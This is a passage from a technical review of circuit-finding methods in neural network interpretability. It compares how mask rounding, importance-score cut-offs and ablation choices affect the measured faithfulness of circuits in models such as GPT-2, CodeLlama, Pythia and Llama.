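| 0 | 0.50 | 17% | 17% | 0.83 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1% | 80% | 0.99 | 1 |

The last column uses Haider and colleagues' cut-off, which keeps a component if log α is above −1.58, meaning its mask is nonzero in more than half of the draws. A component whose mask is typically 0.12 during training therefore runs at full strength in the circuit. This rounding error restores parts of the original model, so it is more likely to make the circuit too large than unfaithful.

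Bhaskar and colleagues control circuit size differently. They penalize the gap between a target t and the current sparsity s, the share of connections removed:

λ₁·(t − s) + λ₂·(t − s)²

The target sparsity rises steadily for most of training, which also adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to keep the actual sparsity close to the target. Runs tend to settle slightly below the target, so the recommended final target is above 1, even though no circuit can be that sparse.

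Their cut-off also depends on the run, and the 0.5 they mention is only an example. In the GPT-2 experiments, they averaged all the mask values and searched for the threshold that would keep that fraction of the masks. The thresholds usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8. For example, masks of 1, 0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and five zeros average 0.3, so the three largest of the ten would stay. If ten duplicates had slightly different masks near 0.1, this rule would keep one instead of removing all ten. But it matches only the number of connections to the mask total, and the connections it rounds up may matter more or less than the ones it rounds down.

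### Annealed sigmoids and step functions

Another way to get mask values near 0 or 1 is to sharpen the mask function gradually. In continuous sparsification, the mask is σ(c·m), where m is the trained parameter and c grows during training. With m = 0.2, the mask is 0.55 at c = 1, 0.88 at c = 10 and almost exactly 1 at c = 100. By the end, only parameters very close to 0 give intermediate masks, so the final cut-off changes little, and training has already adjusted the masks to one another. But the curve also becomes flat away from 0, so gradients can no longer switch a mask between on and off if it was pushed the wrong way while its value was still intermediate.

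Michael Lepori and colleagues used this schedule in circuit probing (2023) to look for the weights that compute a hypothesized intermediate variable. Philipp Mondorf and colleagues used it in *Circuit Compositions* (2024) to find circuits for ten string-editing operations.

A step function removes intermediate values altogether. In a method called DiscoGP, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, draw a random score s between 0 and 1 for each weight and connection and compute

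mask = [step(s) − s] + s

where step(s) is 1 if s is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. In the forward pass the two copies of s cancel, which leaves 0 or 1. When computing gradients, the software treats the bracket as a constant, so the mask behaves like s. This is a straight-through estimator.

In DiscoGP, an undecided connection is fully on in about half of the passes and fully off in the rest, whereas a soft mask leaves it half-open. Suppose a circuit needs exactly one of two duplicate components. If both are undecided, the circuit has exactly one in only about half of the passes, so training favors settling on one copy, which it doesn't do with soft masks.

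Gao and colleagues also leave out the randomness. Their mask is a step function that depends only on whether a trained parameter, kept between −1 and 1, is above 0. They tried hard concrete masks for pruning too, but could not get them to outperform the step function.

### What intermediate mask values can carry

An intermediate mask value can adjust the strength of a component's effect. Suppose a component adds 2 to the logit of the right name on the original prompt and subtracts 2 on the altered prompt, which calls for a different name. A mask of 1 gives +2, a mask of 0.5 gives 0, and a mask of 0, which fully ablates the component, gives −2 and so favours the wrong name. Rounding the 0.5 mask in either direction changes the logit by 2.

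With many masks, such adjustments can amount to retraining the model. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson count 32,491 connections in GPT-2 Small, and most mask training on it has used 200 prompts or fewer. Thousands of finely tuned masks can store information about a task that would not fit in the same number of yes-or-no choices.

Haider and colleagues argue that even with on-off masks, pruning under zero or mean ablation might build a new solution out of the model's parts instead of uncovering the one the model uses. They compare this to the finding that large random networks can contain subnetworks that do a task without any training. Scoring a circuit on fresh prompts detects masks that work only on the training prompts, but not a new solution that generalizes.

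The size penalty affects how much training favors intermediate mask values. A penalty on the sum of the masks is half as large for a mask of 0.5 as for a mask of 1. The hard concrete penalty shrinks much less. In the table above, moving log α from 3 to 0 halves the typical mask but lowers the penalty only from 0.99 to 0.83. Nicola De Cao and colleagues used this penalty in DiffMask (2020), an early method that masks input tokens to find which ones a prediction depends on. The random draws also discourage intermediate values, since a circuit that needs a mask of exactly 0.5 does badly whenever the draw gives 0 or 1. Still, the penalty is never larger for 0.5 than for 1, so it doesn't force masks to 0 or 1.

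Li and Janson encountered this limit. They expected masks trained without random sampling to get stuck at whatever intermediate values best suited the task. But even with hard concrete masks, which are randomly sampled, 10,000 training batches did not settle whether to keep or remove many connections.

Their own method, uniform gradient sampling, uses intermediate mask values only for measurement. Each connection has an estimated probability θ of belonging to the circuit, and in most passes its mask is exactly 0 or 1. With probability θ(1 − θ), the mask is instead a random number between 0 and 1, and the algorithm records the slope of the loss at that point. The slope averaged over the whole interval equals the difference in loss between keeping the connection and ablating it, which should determine whether the connection is kept. About a quarter of the draws are intermediate when θ = 0.5,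 falling to about one in a hundred when θ = 0.99. By the end of training, nearly all the connections had settled near 0 or 1, so the choice of cut-off had little effect.

Soft masks can also distort other quantities trained at the same time. Li and Janson replace each ablated component with a trained constant. Suppose the component's real value is 10 and the circuit works best with 6. At a mask of 0.5, the best constant is 2, since half of 10 plus half of 2 is 6. If the mask is then rounded down to 0, the circuit receives 2 instead of 6. Li and Janson avoid this by updating a constant only in passes where the mask is exactly 0, and they retrain the constants once the circuit is fixed.

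### Edge Pruning on GPT-2 and CodeLlama

Bhaskar and colleagues tested their method, Edge Pruning, on GPT-2 Small with three kinds of prompt. The first is the John-and-Mary task, in versions with one sentence template and with 30. In the second, the model has to give the end year of a war that began in, say, 1743, and any later year counts as right. In the third, it has to give the pronoun that fits a name. They trained the masks for 3,000 steps and, unlike earlier studies, scored the rounded circuits on separate test prompts.

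On the 30-template task, circuits with 96.6% of the connections removed had a KL divergence of 0.25 from the model after training on 200 prompts, and 0.20 after training on 100,000. The search procedure ACDC reached 0.92 with 200 prompts and 0.88 with 400. Guessing at random between the two names scores 0.69. If the model were certain of its answer, a KL divergence of 0.20 would mean the circuit gave that answer a probability of 82%.

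Bhaskar and colleagues give no scores for the soft masks, so we can't calculate how much faithfulness rounding lost. The best of these circuits had a KL divergence of 0.20 after rounding. Since KL divergence is never negative, rounding added at most 0.20, and it may even have lowered the divergence.

The smallest circuits are less faithful, but how much less depends on the measure. A pronoun circuit with 99.79% of connections removed had a KL divergence of 0.49. Its logit difference still favoured the right pronoun by 0.97 on average, but it chose the right pronoun on only 55% of prompts and gave the same answer as the model on 64%.

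Many of the choices about which connections to keep appear to be arbitrary. When Bhaskar and colleagues trained masks from 12 random starting points, the circuits had similar sizes and similar faithfulness, but any two of them typically shared only 50 to 70% of the connections that either contained. Spare connections in the model that can replace each other would explain this. Bhaskar and colleagues also removed single connections from the circuit and from the full model. Connections that mattered in the model also mattered in the circuit, but removing some that the model could do without had a small effect in the circuit, perhaps because it lacked the model's backup connections.

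For CodeLlama-13B, the task was to evaluate Boolean expressions such as "(not False) and True". Bhaskar and colleagues trained one circuit on prompts that state the task and another on prompts that give three solved examples. Each circuit has less than 0.04% of the model's connections.

| Prompt type | Connections in circuit | Model's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy | Match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
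| Instruction | 1,041 | 82.00% | 79.25% | 90.00% |
| Three examples | 1,464 | 89.25% | 87.25% | 91.25% |

The circuits lose less than 3 points of accuracy, but the instruction circuit disagrees with the model on 10% of prompts. If both always answer "True" or "False", the model is right and the circuit wrong on about 6.4% of all prompts, and the reverse is true on about 3.6%. On prompts with solved examples, which the circuit was not trained on, its match accuracy drops to 79%. The scores before rounding are missing here too.

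Edge Pruning also recovered the known circuits of two small transformers compiled from programs, where there is a right answer to compare with.

### DiscoGP and node pruning

Yu and colleagues test DiscoGP with zero ablation, which they consider stricter than patching because patched values can retain information about the original input. On the John-and-Mary task, a circuit with 2.03% of the connections and 1.79% of the weights got every answer right, and its KL divergence from the model was 0.02. When they removed the circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 49.2%, about chance. The forward pass is binary throughout training, so DiscoGP has no soft circuit to compare with the final one. They do not report the relevant comparison, which is between the final circuit and the random circuits drawn during training.

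Their KL divergence covers only the candidate answers. Haider and colleagues reran DiscoGP alongside Edge Pruning and their own node pruning, and measured KL divergence over the whole vocabulary.

| Task | Edge Pruning: KL, accuracy | DiscoGP: KL, accuracy | Node pruning: KL, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 0.169, 95.2% | 6.687, 93.1% | 0.466, 95.8% |
| Pronouns | 0.070, 98.8% | 5.090, 95.2% | 0.337, 98.4% |
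| End year | 0.044, 97.0% | 2.812, 61.5% | 0.048, 99.2% |

On the first task, DiscoGP's circuit is nearly as accurate as the others, but its output distribution is very different from the model's. Its training loss may be part of the reason. The loss is lowest when the circuit gives the model's top answer a probability of 1, even if the model gave it only 0.6, and it doesn't depend on how the circuit divides the remaining probability. DiscoGP's use of zero ablation probably also contributes, since the other two methods use altered prompts instead.

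Node pruning masks whole layers, attention heads and single neurons at the same time, and rounding a layer's mask to 0 also switches off everything inside that layer. Its John-and-Mary circuit drops 76% of the attention heads and 74% of the neurons in the first half of the MLPs, while Edge Pruning drops 43% of the heads and no neurons. Node pruning matches Edge Pruning in accuracy but has a higher KL divergence on the first two tasks. Part of the difference may come from its training loss, which also rewards a wide margin between the right and wrong answers. Haider and colleagues do not report how the soft masks scored, so one cannot tell from the table how much of the KL divergence comes from rounding. On the end-year task, though, rounding can have added at most 0.048 for node pruning and 0.044 for Edge Pruning.

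### Undecided connections and sparse features

Li and Janson come closest to testing rounding directly. With hard concrete masks, they kept connections whose trained parameter was above 0.5, and noticed that also including those between −1 and 0.5 generally made no difference to performance. This compares two discrete circuits, so it doesn't measure the gap between a soft mask and its rounded version. But it suggests that the connections with intermediate values had little effect even when all were included, which may be why training left them at those values.

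With uniform gradient sampling, they found a John-and-Mary circuit of 385 connections, 1.2% of the total, with a KL divergence of 0.22. They again report no score from before the cut-off, but the rounding loss is probably small because nearly all of these masks had already settled.

Researchers have also trained masks over SAE features. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes circuits in a 9-billion-parameter Google model with SAEs at four points, about ten layers apart. Continuous sparsification selects the features by training the masks to match the model's logit difference when the other features are mean-ablated. One circuit of fewer than 20 features recovered 95% of the model's performance. On verb agreement, removing a whole circuit of 55 features reduced the model's performance to chance.

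The 95% reflects the combined losses from omitted features, rounded masks and SAE reconstruction error. The write-up doesn't give the rounding rule or a score for the soft masks. The selected features also keep their graded strengths, so the result isn't evidence that the features themselves can be treated as on or off.

The selection of features was fairly stable. Across ten masks trained with different size penalties, features in the smaller circuits nearly always reappeared in the larger ones. One circuit also helped the researchers predict a mistake by the full model. The circuit handled Python dictionary lookups with features that respond to repeated words, so the researchers wrote a dictionary in which "Ethan" appeared only as a value and then looked it up as a key. Python would report an error, but the full model gave the error message a probability of 8% and "1", the start of a number,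 66%.

### Refitting a circuit after rounding

Gao and colleagues train with a step function, so converting their masks to 0 and 1 loses nothing. They still had to adjust the circuits afterwards. They wanted the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15 (about an 86% probability for the right answer), but training minimizes a weighted sum of task loss and circuit size, so it can end at a different loss. They therefore searched for the number of nodes that exactly reached the target. This number sometimes differed substantially from the number training had produced, though they do not say by how much.

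The step function may contribute to this mismatch. A node with a trained parameter of 0.9 and one with 0.1 are both fully on during training, so which parameter is larger never affects the output. If the search removes nodes in order of their parameters, it relies on a ranking that training influenced only indirectly.

The circuits' probabilities were also often badly calibrated, so Gao and colleagues fitted a scale and a shift to the final logits. They say it is unclear whether this adjustment is principled in general.

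A refit can lower a circuit's loss without changing any of its answers. Suppose a circuit favours the right answer on every prompt, but only by a logit difference of 0.5. Its loss is 0.47. Multiplying the logits by 4 raises the difference to 2 and lowers the loss to 0.13, which is below the target. A shift that differs between the two answers can also correct wrong answers. Suppose the logit of A exceeds that of B by 3 on prompts where A is right and by 1 on prompts where B is right, so the circuit always answers A. Subtracting 2 from the logit of A changes these differences to 1 and −1, which makes every answer right.

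A refitted circuit can support the claim that its nodes carry the information the task needs. In both examples the circuit already separated the two kinds of prompt, and a few fitted numbers that are the same for every prompt could not have done that. The refitted circuit is weaker evidence that the circuit reproduces the model, because the scale and shift may compensate for parts that the circuit leaves out. The refit also targets the correct answers instead of the model's probabilities, so it can make the circuit more confident than the model.

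In one case, Gao and colleagues identified what the scale replaced. In the circuit that closes Python brackets, the last MLP reads a signal for nested lists and passes it to the output. Removing the MLP raises the loss, but strengthening the signal directly prevents this and has the same effect as rescaling the logits. To check that the MLP did little else, they replaced the relevant outputs with a linear approximation, which raised the loss by 0.000058 per token. Setting the outputs to zero raised it by 0.000269. In a similar test on a redundant attention layer, the corresponding increases were 0.0007 and 0.004. Rescaling therefore lost little in this circuit.

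They warn against rescaling freely, because it can hide superposition, where several features share the same units. Two nodes may have correlated activations on the task but carry different information elsewhere, and a circuit that merges them into one rescaled node would miss the difference. Most of their circuits lack a check like the one on the bracket circuit, and they do not report the losses before refitting. Match accuracy would help here, since multiplying all the logits by a positive number cannot change which answer has the highest logit.

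## Ablation tests of circuits cut from ranked importance scores

Instead of training masks, researchers can score each connection by how much the model's output depends on it and keep those that score above a cut-off. The scores are used only to select connections, and every kept connection runs at full strength. There is therefore no soft circuit to round, and all of the lost faithfulness is pruning loss. The size of this loss depends on the cut-off and on whether scores for single connections predict the effect of removing thousands at once.

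### ACDC's threshold

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, which starts with the whole model and works back from the output. At each component, it removes incoming connections one at a time by replacing each connection's signal with its signal on an altered prompt. If a removal raises the KL divergence from the original model by less than a threshold τ, ACDC makes it permanent. On the end-year task in GPT-2 Small, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

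ACDC's threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on five of the open Pythia language models, on a task where the model reads a random sequence, sees its beginning again and must copy the next token. For the largest model they chose a threshold of 0.00063, and the resulting circuit had a KL divergence of 0.50. About 800 removals that each added 0.00063 would produce that divergence, and the search had removed about 78,000 connections.

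ACDC handles duplicates better than a cut-off on masks. If either of two connections can do the same job, ACDC removes the one it tries first and keeps the other, because removing both would do damage. Which one it keeps depends on the order of the search, and Conmy and colleagues report one case where the order changed their results. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the search on new samples of the same kind of prompt, they got circuits with different connections that worked equally well.

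The threshold also affects which kinds of components appear. In the John-and-Mary task, some attention heads lower the logit of the correct name. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC missed these heads when it used logit difference as its metric, and recovered them with KL divergence only at very small thresholds.

### Scores from gradients

ACDC needs thousands of runs of the model for each task. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every connection from two forward passes and one backward pass. If a connection carries the signal z on the original prompt and z′ on the altered one, its score is

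(z′ − z) · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss, on the original prompt, with respect to the input of the receiving component. Researchers then rank the connections by the absolute size of their scores.

The gradient describes only small changes around z, but patching can change z by a large amount. Suppose the loss is max(0, 1 − z), with z = 3 and z′ = 0. Patching raises the loss from 0 to 1, but the slope at z = 3 is zero, so EAP gives the connection a score of zero. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) therefore introduces EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients"), which averages the gradient over several blends of the original and altered inputs. If z changes evenly across five blends, it takes the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is −1 at the first value and 0 at the others, so the average is −0.2 and the score is 0.6. This is still below the true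 change of 1, but the connection may now rank high enough to be included in the circuit.

EAP-IG can also use KL divergence as its loss, unlike EAP, which takes the gradient where the model is compared with itself. The divergence there is zero, its minimum, so the gradient is zero for every connection.

### Cutting thousands of connections together

Even exact scores for single connections can be a poor guide to cutting many at once. Suppose two heads both supply the right name, and a later component uses whichever signal is larger. Removing either head's connection alone changes nothing, so both score zero. Any cut-off above zero removes both connections, and the later component no longer receives the name.

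Small effects also accumulate. A circuit of 500 connections in GPT-2 Small leaves out 31,991 others. The model's average logit difference on the John-and-Mary task is 3.80, and if each omitted connection contributed 0.0001 to it, leaving them all out would reduce it by 3.2. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP and EAP-IG scores also both estimate the effects of patching poorly, with errors that look small for one connection but add up over the whole model.

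A third problem is that the highest-scoring connections may not join up. A component that sends a strong signal to the output is useless in a circuit that contains none of its inputs. Hanna and colleagues reduce this problem with a greedy search, which starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring connection that leads into a component already in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite disconnected pieces as a reason to prefer ACDC to methods that keep the top-ranked connections. In Pythia models with more than 160 million parameters, their EAP-IG circuits recovered 2–15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC circuits of the same size.

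### Faithfulness as the cut-off moves

Hanna and colleagues measured the faithfulness of circuits in GPT-2 Small on six tasks. The circuits had 30 to 1,000 connections, and sometimes up to 2,000. They compared EAP and EAP-IG with exact scores, obtained by patching each connection separately. They aimed to recover at least 85% of the model's performance with 1–2% of its connections.

A faithfulness of 100% means that the circuit matches the model's performance on the original prompts, and 0% means that it matches the model's performance on the altered ones, so the performance that counts as 0% differs between tasks. When the task is to name a capital's country, the model's logit difference is 6.12 on the original prompts and −6.72 on the altered ones. A circuit with no preference between the two countries has a logit difference of 0 but scores 52%, and one that scores 85% has only 69% of the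 model's logit difference on the original prompts. On the John-and-Mary task, the model's logit difference on the altered prompts is 0.03, so a circuit with no preference scores about 0%.

On the John-and-Mary task, circuits built from exact scores soon passed 0.8, while EAP and EAP-IG circuits levelled off at 0.6. EAP-IG beat EAP by at least 0.2 on capitals and by about 0.1 on end years. The largest gaps were on verb agreement and on naming categories:

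- For verb agreement, EAP circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 connections. EAP had underrated the connection from the input to the first MLP, which is essential. The 100- and 200-connection circuits had so many heads without inputs that nothing remained after the researchers removed the dead ends.
- For naming a category ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems"), an EAP-IG circuit based on KL divergence was fully faithful at 2,000 connections, when the EAP circuit was only halfway there.

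These curves don't show a natural cut-off. Some level off, but where they do so depends on the scoring method as well as the task. The EAP-IG curve for John and Mary levels off at 0.6, but this isn't the limit for a small circuit, since a better ranking passes 0.8. The late rise on verb agreement is also misleading, because it comes from one badly scored connection.

ACDC's threshold is no easier to choose. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried 11 values between 0.01 and 0.000001 and picked a compromise between circuit size and KL divergence for each model. The resulting circuits contain between 2.6% and 32.9% of the connections. Moving to the next higher or lower threshold changed the size of a circuit by a factor of two or three. Their main result concerns how well circuits found with common words work on rare ones, and vice versa. The same change in threshold shifted that result by at most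 5.5 percentage points, so a conclusion can be stable even when the boundary of the circuit is arbitrary.

### Scores for the whole curve

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, avoid choosing a cut-off by scoring the whole curve. They measure faithfulness f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and compute two areas:

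CPR = ∫ f(k) dk,  CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

Here k is the share of connections in the circuit. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that perform the task well, even if they outperform the model. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is zero only if circuits of every size match the model's logit difference, so it is the more relevant score for an explanation. The table gives CMD for some of the methods.

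| Method | John and Mary, GPT-2 Small | John and Mary, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact score for each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients, whole components | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
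| Learned masks (uniform gradient sampling) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – |

Exact scores do best on GPT-2 Small but badly on Qwen-2.5, a small model from Alibaba. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Patching connections one at a time is so slow that they had to use fewer prompts, and the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing several. Interactions between connections can't fully explain the result, since the masks are learned over many connections at once and still don't do best.

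A low CMD is weak evidence that small circuits are faithful, because the area weights each circuit size by the range of k it covers. Half of the weight goes to circuits with more than half of the model's connections. If a method's circuits recovered nothing with 2% of the connections or fewer, and everything with 5% or more, its CMD would be about 0.03. That is the same as EAP-IG's on GPT-2 Small, where 2% is 650 connections. The score therefore doesn't show whether a circuit small enough to read works at all. The same arithmetic explains the score for random circuits, since a method whose circuits recover nothing until they include the whole model would get 0.75.

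*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) raises another objection to CMD. A method that correctly identifies strongly harmful components will include them in its small circuits, which lowers f and worsens the score. The objection is reasonable if the benchmark is meant to test whether a method finds important components. But a small circuit that has the harmful components without enough of the helpful ones predicts the model's behavior badly, so CMD should penalize it.

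### Circuit size at a faithfulness of 0.9

Another way to compare methods is to fix faithfulness and report circuit size. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) does this for ten behaviours of GPT-2 Small, using twenty pairs of prompts for each. It defines faithfulness as 1 − KL/KL_cut, where KL_cut is the divergence when every connection is ablated. Besides ACDC and EAP-IG, Khadka tested a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to prune circuits, which can prune for behaviours it was not trained on. The table shows how many connections each method needed. For EAP-IG, it gives the smaller of two circuits, one based on logit difference and the other on KL divergence.

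| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | Trained pruner |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| End year | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| Python docstring | 502 | 2,000 | 725 (reached 0.89) |
| Pronoun | 67 | 100 | 390 |
| Verb agreement | 163 | 700 | 440 |
| Acronym | 103 | 100 | 445 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | not reached with 3,000 | 290 |
| Opposite syllogism | 155 | 2,000 | 700 |
| Capital of a country | not reached (0.72 with 113) | 3,000 | 650 (reached 0.89) |
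| Multiple choice | 217 | 2,000 | 700 |

The size of a "faithful circuit" depends on the search method as well as the model. For John and Mary, ACDC needs only 211 connections, while EAP-IG needs almost five times as many. But ACDC's search takes a lot of compute, with 3,401 to 19,940 runs of the model per behaviour.

Khadka tried only three thresholds for ACDC (0.001, 0.003 and 0.01), so even smaller circuits might reach 0.9. The limited choice of thresholds may also explain the failure on capitals, since a threshold below 0.001 would keep more connections. Induction, in which a model continues a sequence it has seen earlier in the text, was harder still. Khadka had to keep the 16,000 or so connections that EAP-IG ranked highest, half of those in the model, before a faithful circuit became possible, and left induction out of the study.

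### Ablating components or connections

All of these figures also depend on how the experimenter removes what lies outside the circuit. The clearest evidence comes from Miller and colleagues, who retested published circuits. The 87% figure for the John-and-Mary circuit comes from ablating whole heads, although the circuit's discoverers had described it as a set of connections between heads. Every connection between two heads in the circuit therefore kept working, including those missing from the original description, such as direct connections from heads that attend to the previous token to heads that copy the name.

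When Miller and colleagues ablated the missing connections as well, the circuit recovered close to 150% on average. The connections absent from the diagram had thus been holding the score down. Other details mattered too:

- Ablating at every token position, instead of only the positions that the circuit leaves out, lowered the scores.
- Prompts that name the two people in one order scored higher than prompts with the other order.
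- Scores rose with the number of prompts used to compute the averages for mean ablation. The discoverers had used about seven per sentence template.
- Even under a single method, the middle half of the prompts could spread over 50 percentage points.

The docstring circuit belongs to a four-layer transformer that predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. Its discoverers reported that it got 58% of prompts right, compared with 56% for the full model. They ran the model on altered prompts and restored the circuit's heads to their values on the original ones. But a restored head passes its signal to every later head, including along connections outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues got a very different score when they ablated connections instead, and accuracy fell sharply when they also enforced the token positions the circuit specifies. Switching from counterfactual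 to mean ablation greatly raised the connection-level circuit's scores.

A third circuit, which recalls the sport that an athlete plays, could name the right sport out of three under mean ablation, but its accuracy fell to zero under counterfactual ablation. Mean ablation substitutes average values, which only remove information about the athlete, while counterfactual ablation substitutes values from a prompt about another athlete, which push the model towards that athlete's sport.

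Ablating whole components sometimes gives a higher score than ablating individual connections. In the copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of any component with at least one connection in the circuit. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only the selected connections. A circuit can therefore look nearly perfect because of connections that are missing from its diagram.

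A figure for faithfulness loss is incomplete without the test that produced it. The John-and-Mary circuit loses 13% under mean ablation of whole heads at particular positions, but ablating connections instead puts its score about 50% above the full model's. Miller and colleagues list six choices that define such a test, including the replacement values, the token positions and whether to ablate components or connections. The seven earlier studies they reviewed all used different combinations. Some choices follow from the explanation, since a circuit made of connections requires a test that ablates connections. The choice between mean and counterfactual values does not, so a careful report would give results for both.

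### Sparse features and error terms

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) apply the same kind of cut-off to SAE features. They estimate each feature's effect with integrated gradients and keep the feature if the absolute effect exceeds a node threshold. A separate threshold selects the connections. Because an SAE only approximates the model's activations, they add an error term at each point, equal to the real activation minus the SAE's reconstruction. With all features and error terms in place, the computation is identical to the model's.

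"Sparse Feature Circuits" tested its circuits on subject-verb agreement by mean-ablating everything outside them. The test excluded the first third of the model because features in early layers respond to particular words, which differed between training and test prompts. Feature circuits of 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance in Pythia-70M, and 500 nodes did so in Google's Gemma-2-2B. Circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to explain half.

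But some of those nodes are error terms, which are entire vectors that nobody has interpreted. Removing the error terms of the residual stream, the running total that carries information from layer to layer, severely damaged the circuits and lowered the highest score they could reach. Removing only those of the attention layers and MLPs did less harm. Part of the measured faithfulness therefore comes from uninterpreted error terms.

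The circuits that people read are much less faithful. For sentences such as "The girl that the teachers see", Marks and colleagues raised the importance threshold until few enough nodes remained to label by hand. The resulting circuits had 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, and both had a faithfulness of 0.21. The labelled diagrams suggest a sensible algorithm that detects whether the subject is singular or plural and carries that information past the clause, but by this measure the circuits account for about a fifth of what the models do on the task.

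### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph applies this approach to a single prompt in a large model. The method, described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., Anthropic, 2025), replaces the model's MLPs with a transcoder, a network that approximates an MLP's output as a sum of sparse features. It then estimates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. Error terms again make up the difference between the approximation and the real model. Before any pruning, the graph matches the model on that prompt by construction, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

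In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built similar graphs from the model's own neurons, so the graphs need no error terms. They kept a neuron if its estimated contribution was at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, this left 257 neurons in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

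Like ACDC's threshold, a cut-off for each neuron doesn't limit the total contribution dropped. A hundred neurons that each contributed 0.4% would all be dropped, removing 40% of the total. Keeping the largest contributors until they add up to a fixed share would avoid this, although the contributions would still be estimated one neuron at a time.

To test the groups, Arora and colleagues multiplied each group's activations by a constant and looked at the model's top answer. The answer changed for every group except "state", each time in the way the group's label suggested. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name capitals of other states. This is good evidence that the groups have the roles in their labels, but it doesn't measure faithfulness, because the rest of the model was still running.

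### Faithfulness and size in later work

For verb agreement, Arora and colleagues tested small sets of neurons by mean-ablating the others. About 200 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B gave nearly perfect faithfulness on held-out prompts, and circuits of SAE features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had counted the entries of an MLP's output as neurons. Using the activations before the MLP's last matrix mixes them made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better scoring method, which treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers when computing gradients, closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

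The connections between neurons are far less sparse than the neurons themselves. Arora and colleagues ranked the connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons. They needed about 100,000 connections, 10% of the candidates, to exceed 80% faithfulness. A list of 200 neurons is short enough to read, but it predicts the model's behavior only if every connection between those neurons is left intact.

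Better scores also made a large difference in image models. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues built circuits from SAE features in the residual stream and left the attention layers out of the diagram. They chose the most important features in the last layer, then the features in the previous layer that most affected those, and so on back to the input. They tested three models on 1,500 photographs and averaged faithfulness over circuits of different sizes.

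| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Features, ordinary gradients | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| Features, corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Neurons, corrected gradients | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |

The circuits in the second and third rows draw on the same features and are the same sizes, so the gain of 20 to 30 points comes entirely from which features were chosen. A small circuit may therefore score low because the ranking is poor, so a low score doesn't prove that the behaviour is too spread out for a small circuit to explain.

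Kim and colleagues cap faithfulness at 1, which makes their averages hard to compare with the benchmark's. Suppose a method's circuits score 0.7 at half the sizes and 1.3 at the other half. The plain average, as in CPR, is 1.0, which looks perfect. The capped average is 0.85, and the average distance from the full model's score of 1, as in CMD, is 0.3.

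## Replacement tests on attention weights

Cutting a circuit out of a model leaves each remaining attention head with graded weights. A description such as "this head attends to the previous word" simplifies those weights too. Researchers can test the description by replacing the head's weights with the simpler pattern and running the trained model without retraining. In the first tests of attention as an explanation, researchers instead deleted the items a model attended to most.

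### Deleting the most-attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, studied text classifiers whose last attention layer represents a document as a weighted average of word or sentence vectors. They set some of the weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. In models that attend to sentences, they compared zeroing the largest weight with zeroing a random one. On 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither changed the prediction, although these models typically had ten or fewer sentences to attend to.

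They then removed items in descending order of weight until the prediction changed. Models that attend to hundreds of words often kept their prediction until a large share of the words was gone. Ranking the items by gradient (how strongly the model's confidence responds to each weight) usually changed the prediction after fewer removals. In every model with an encoder below the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did.

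This is partly because a recurrent encoder reads the whole text first and can spread the same evidence over the vectors of many words. Predictions changed sooner with an encoder that sees only neighbouring words, and sooner still with no encoder. The attention ranking was about as good as the gradient ranking when there was no encoder.

Deleting the top items tests whether they are necessary, but a binarized explanation only requires them to be sufficient. If each of ten sentences is enough to label a question "Sports", the prediction stays the same when the top nine are removed, and also when only the top one is kept. In the earlier formula for dropped attention, a binarized explanation replaces the head's output with K, the average of the kept values, whereas deletion replaces it with D, the average of the others.

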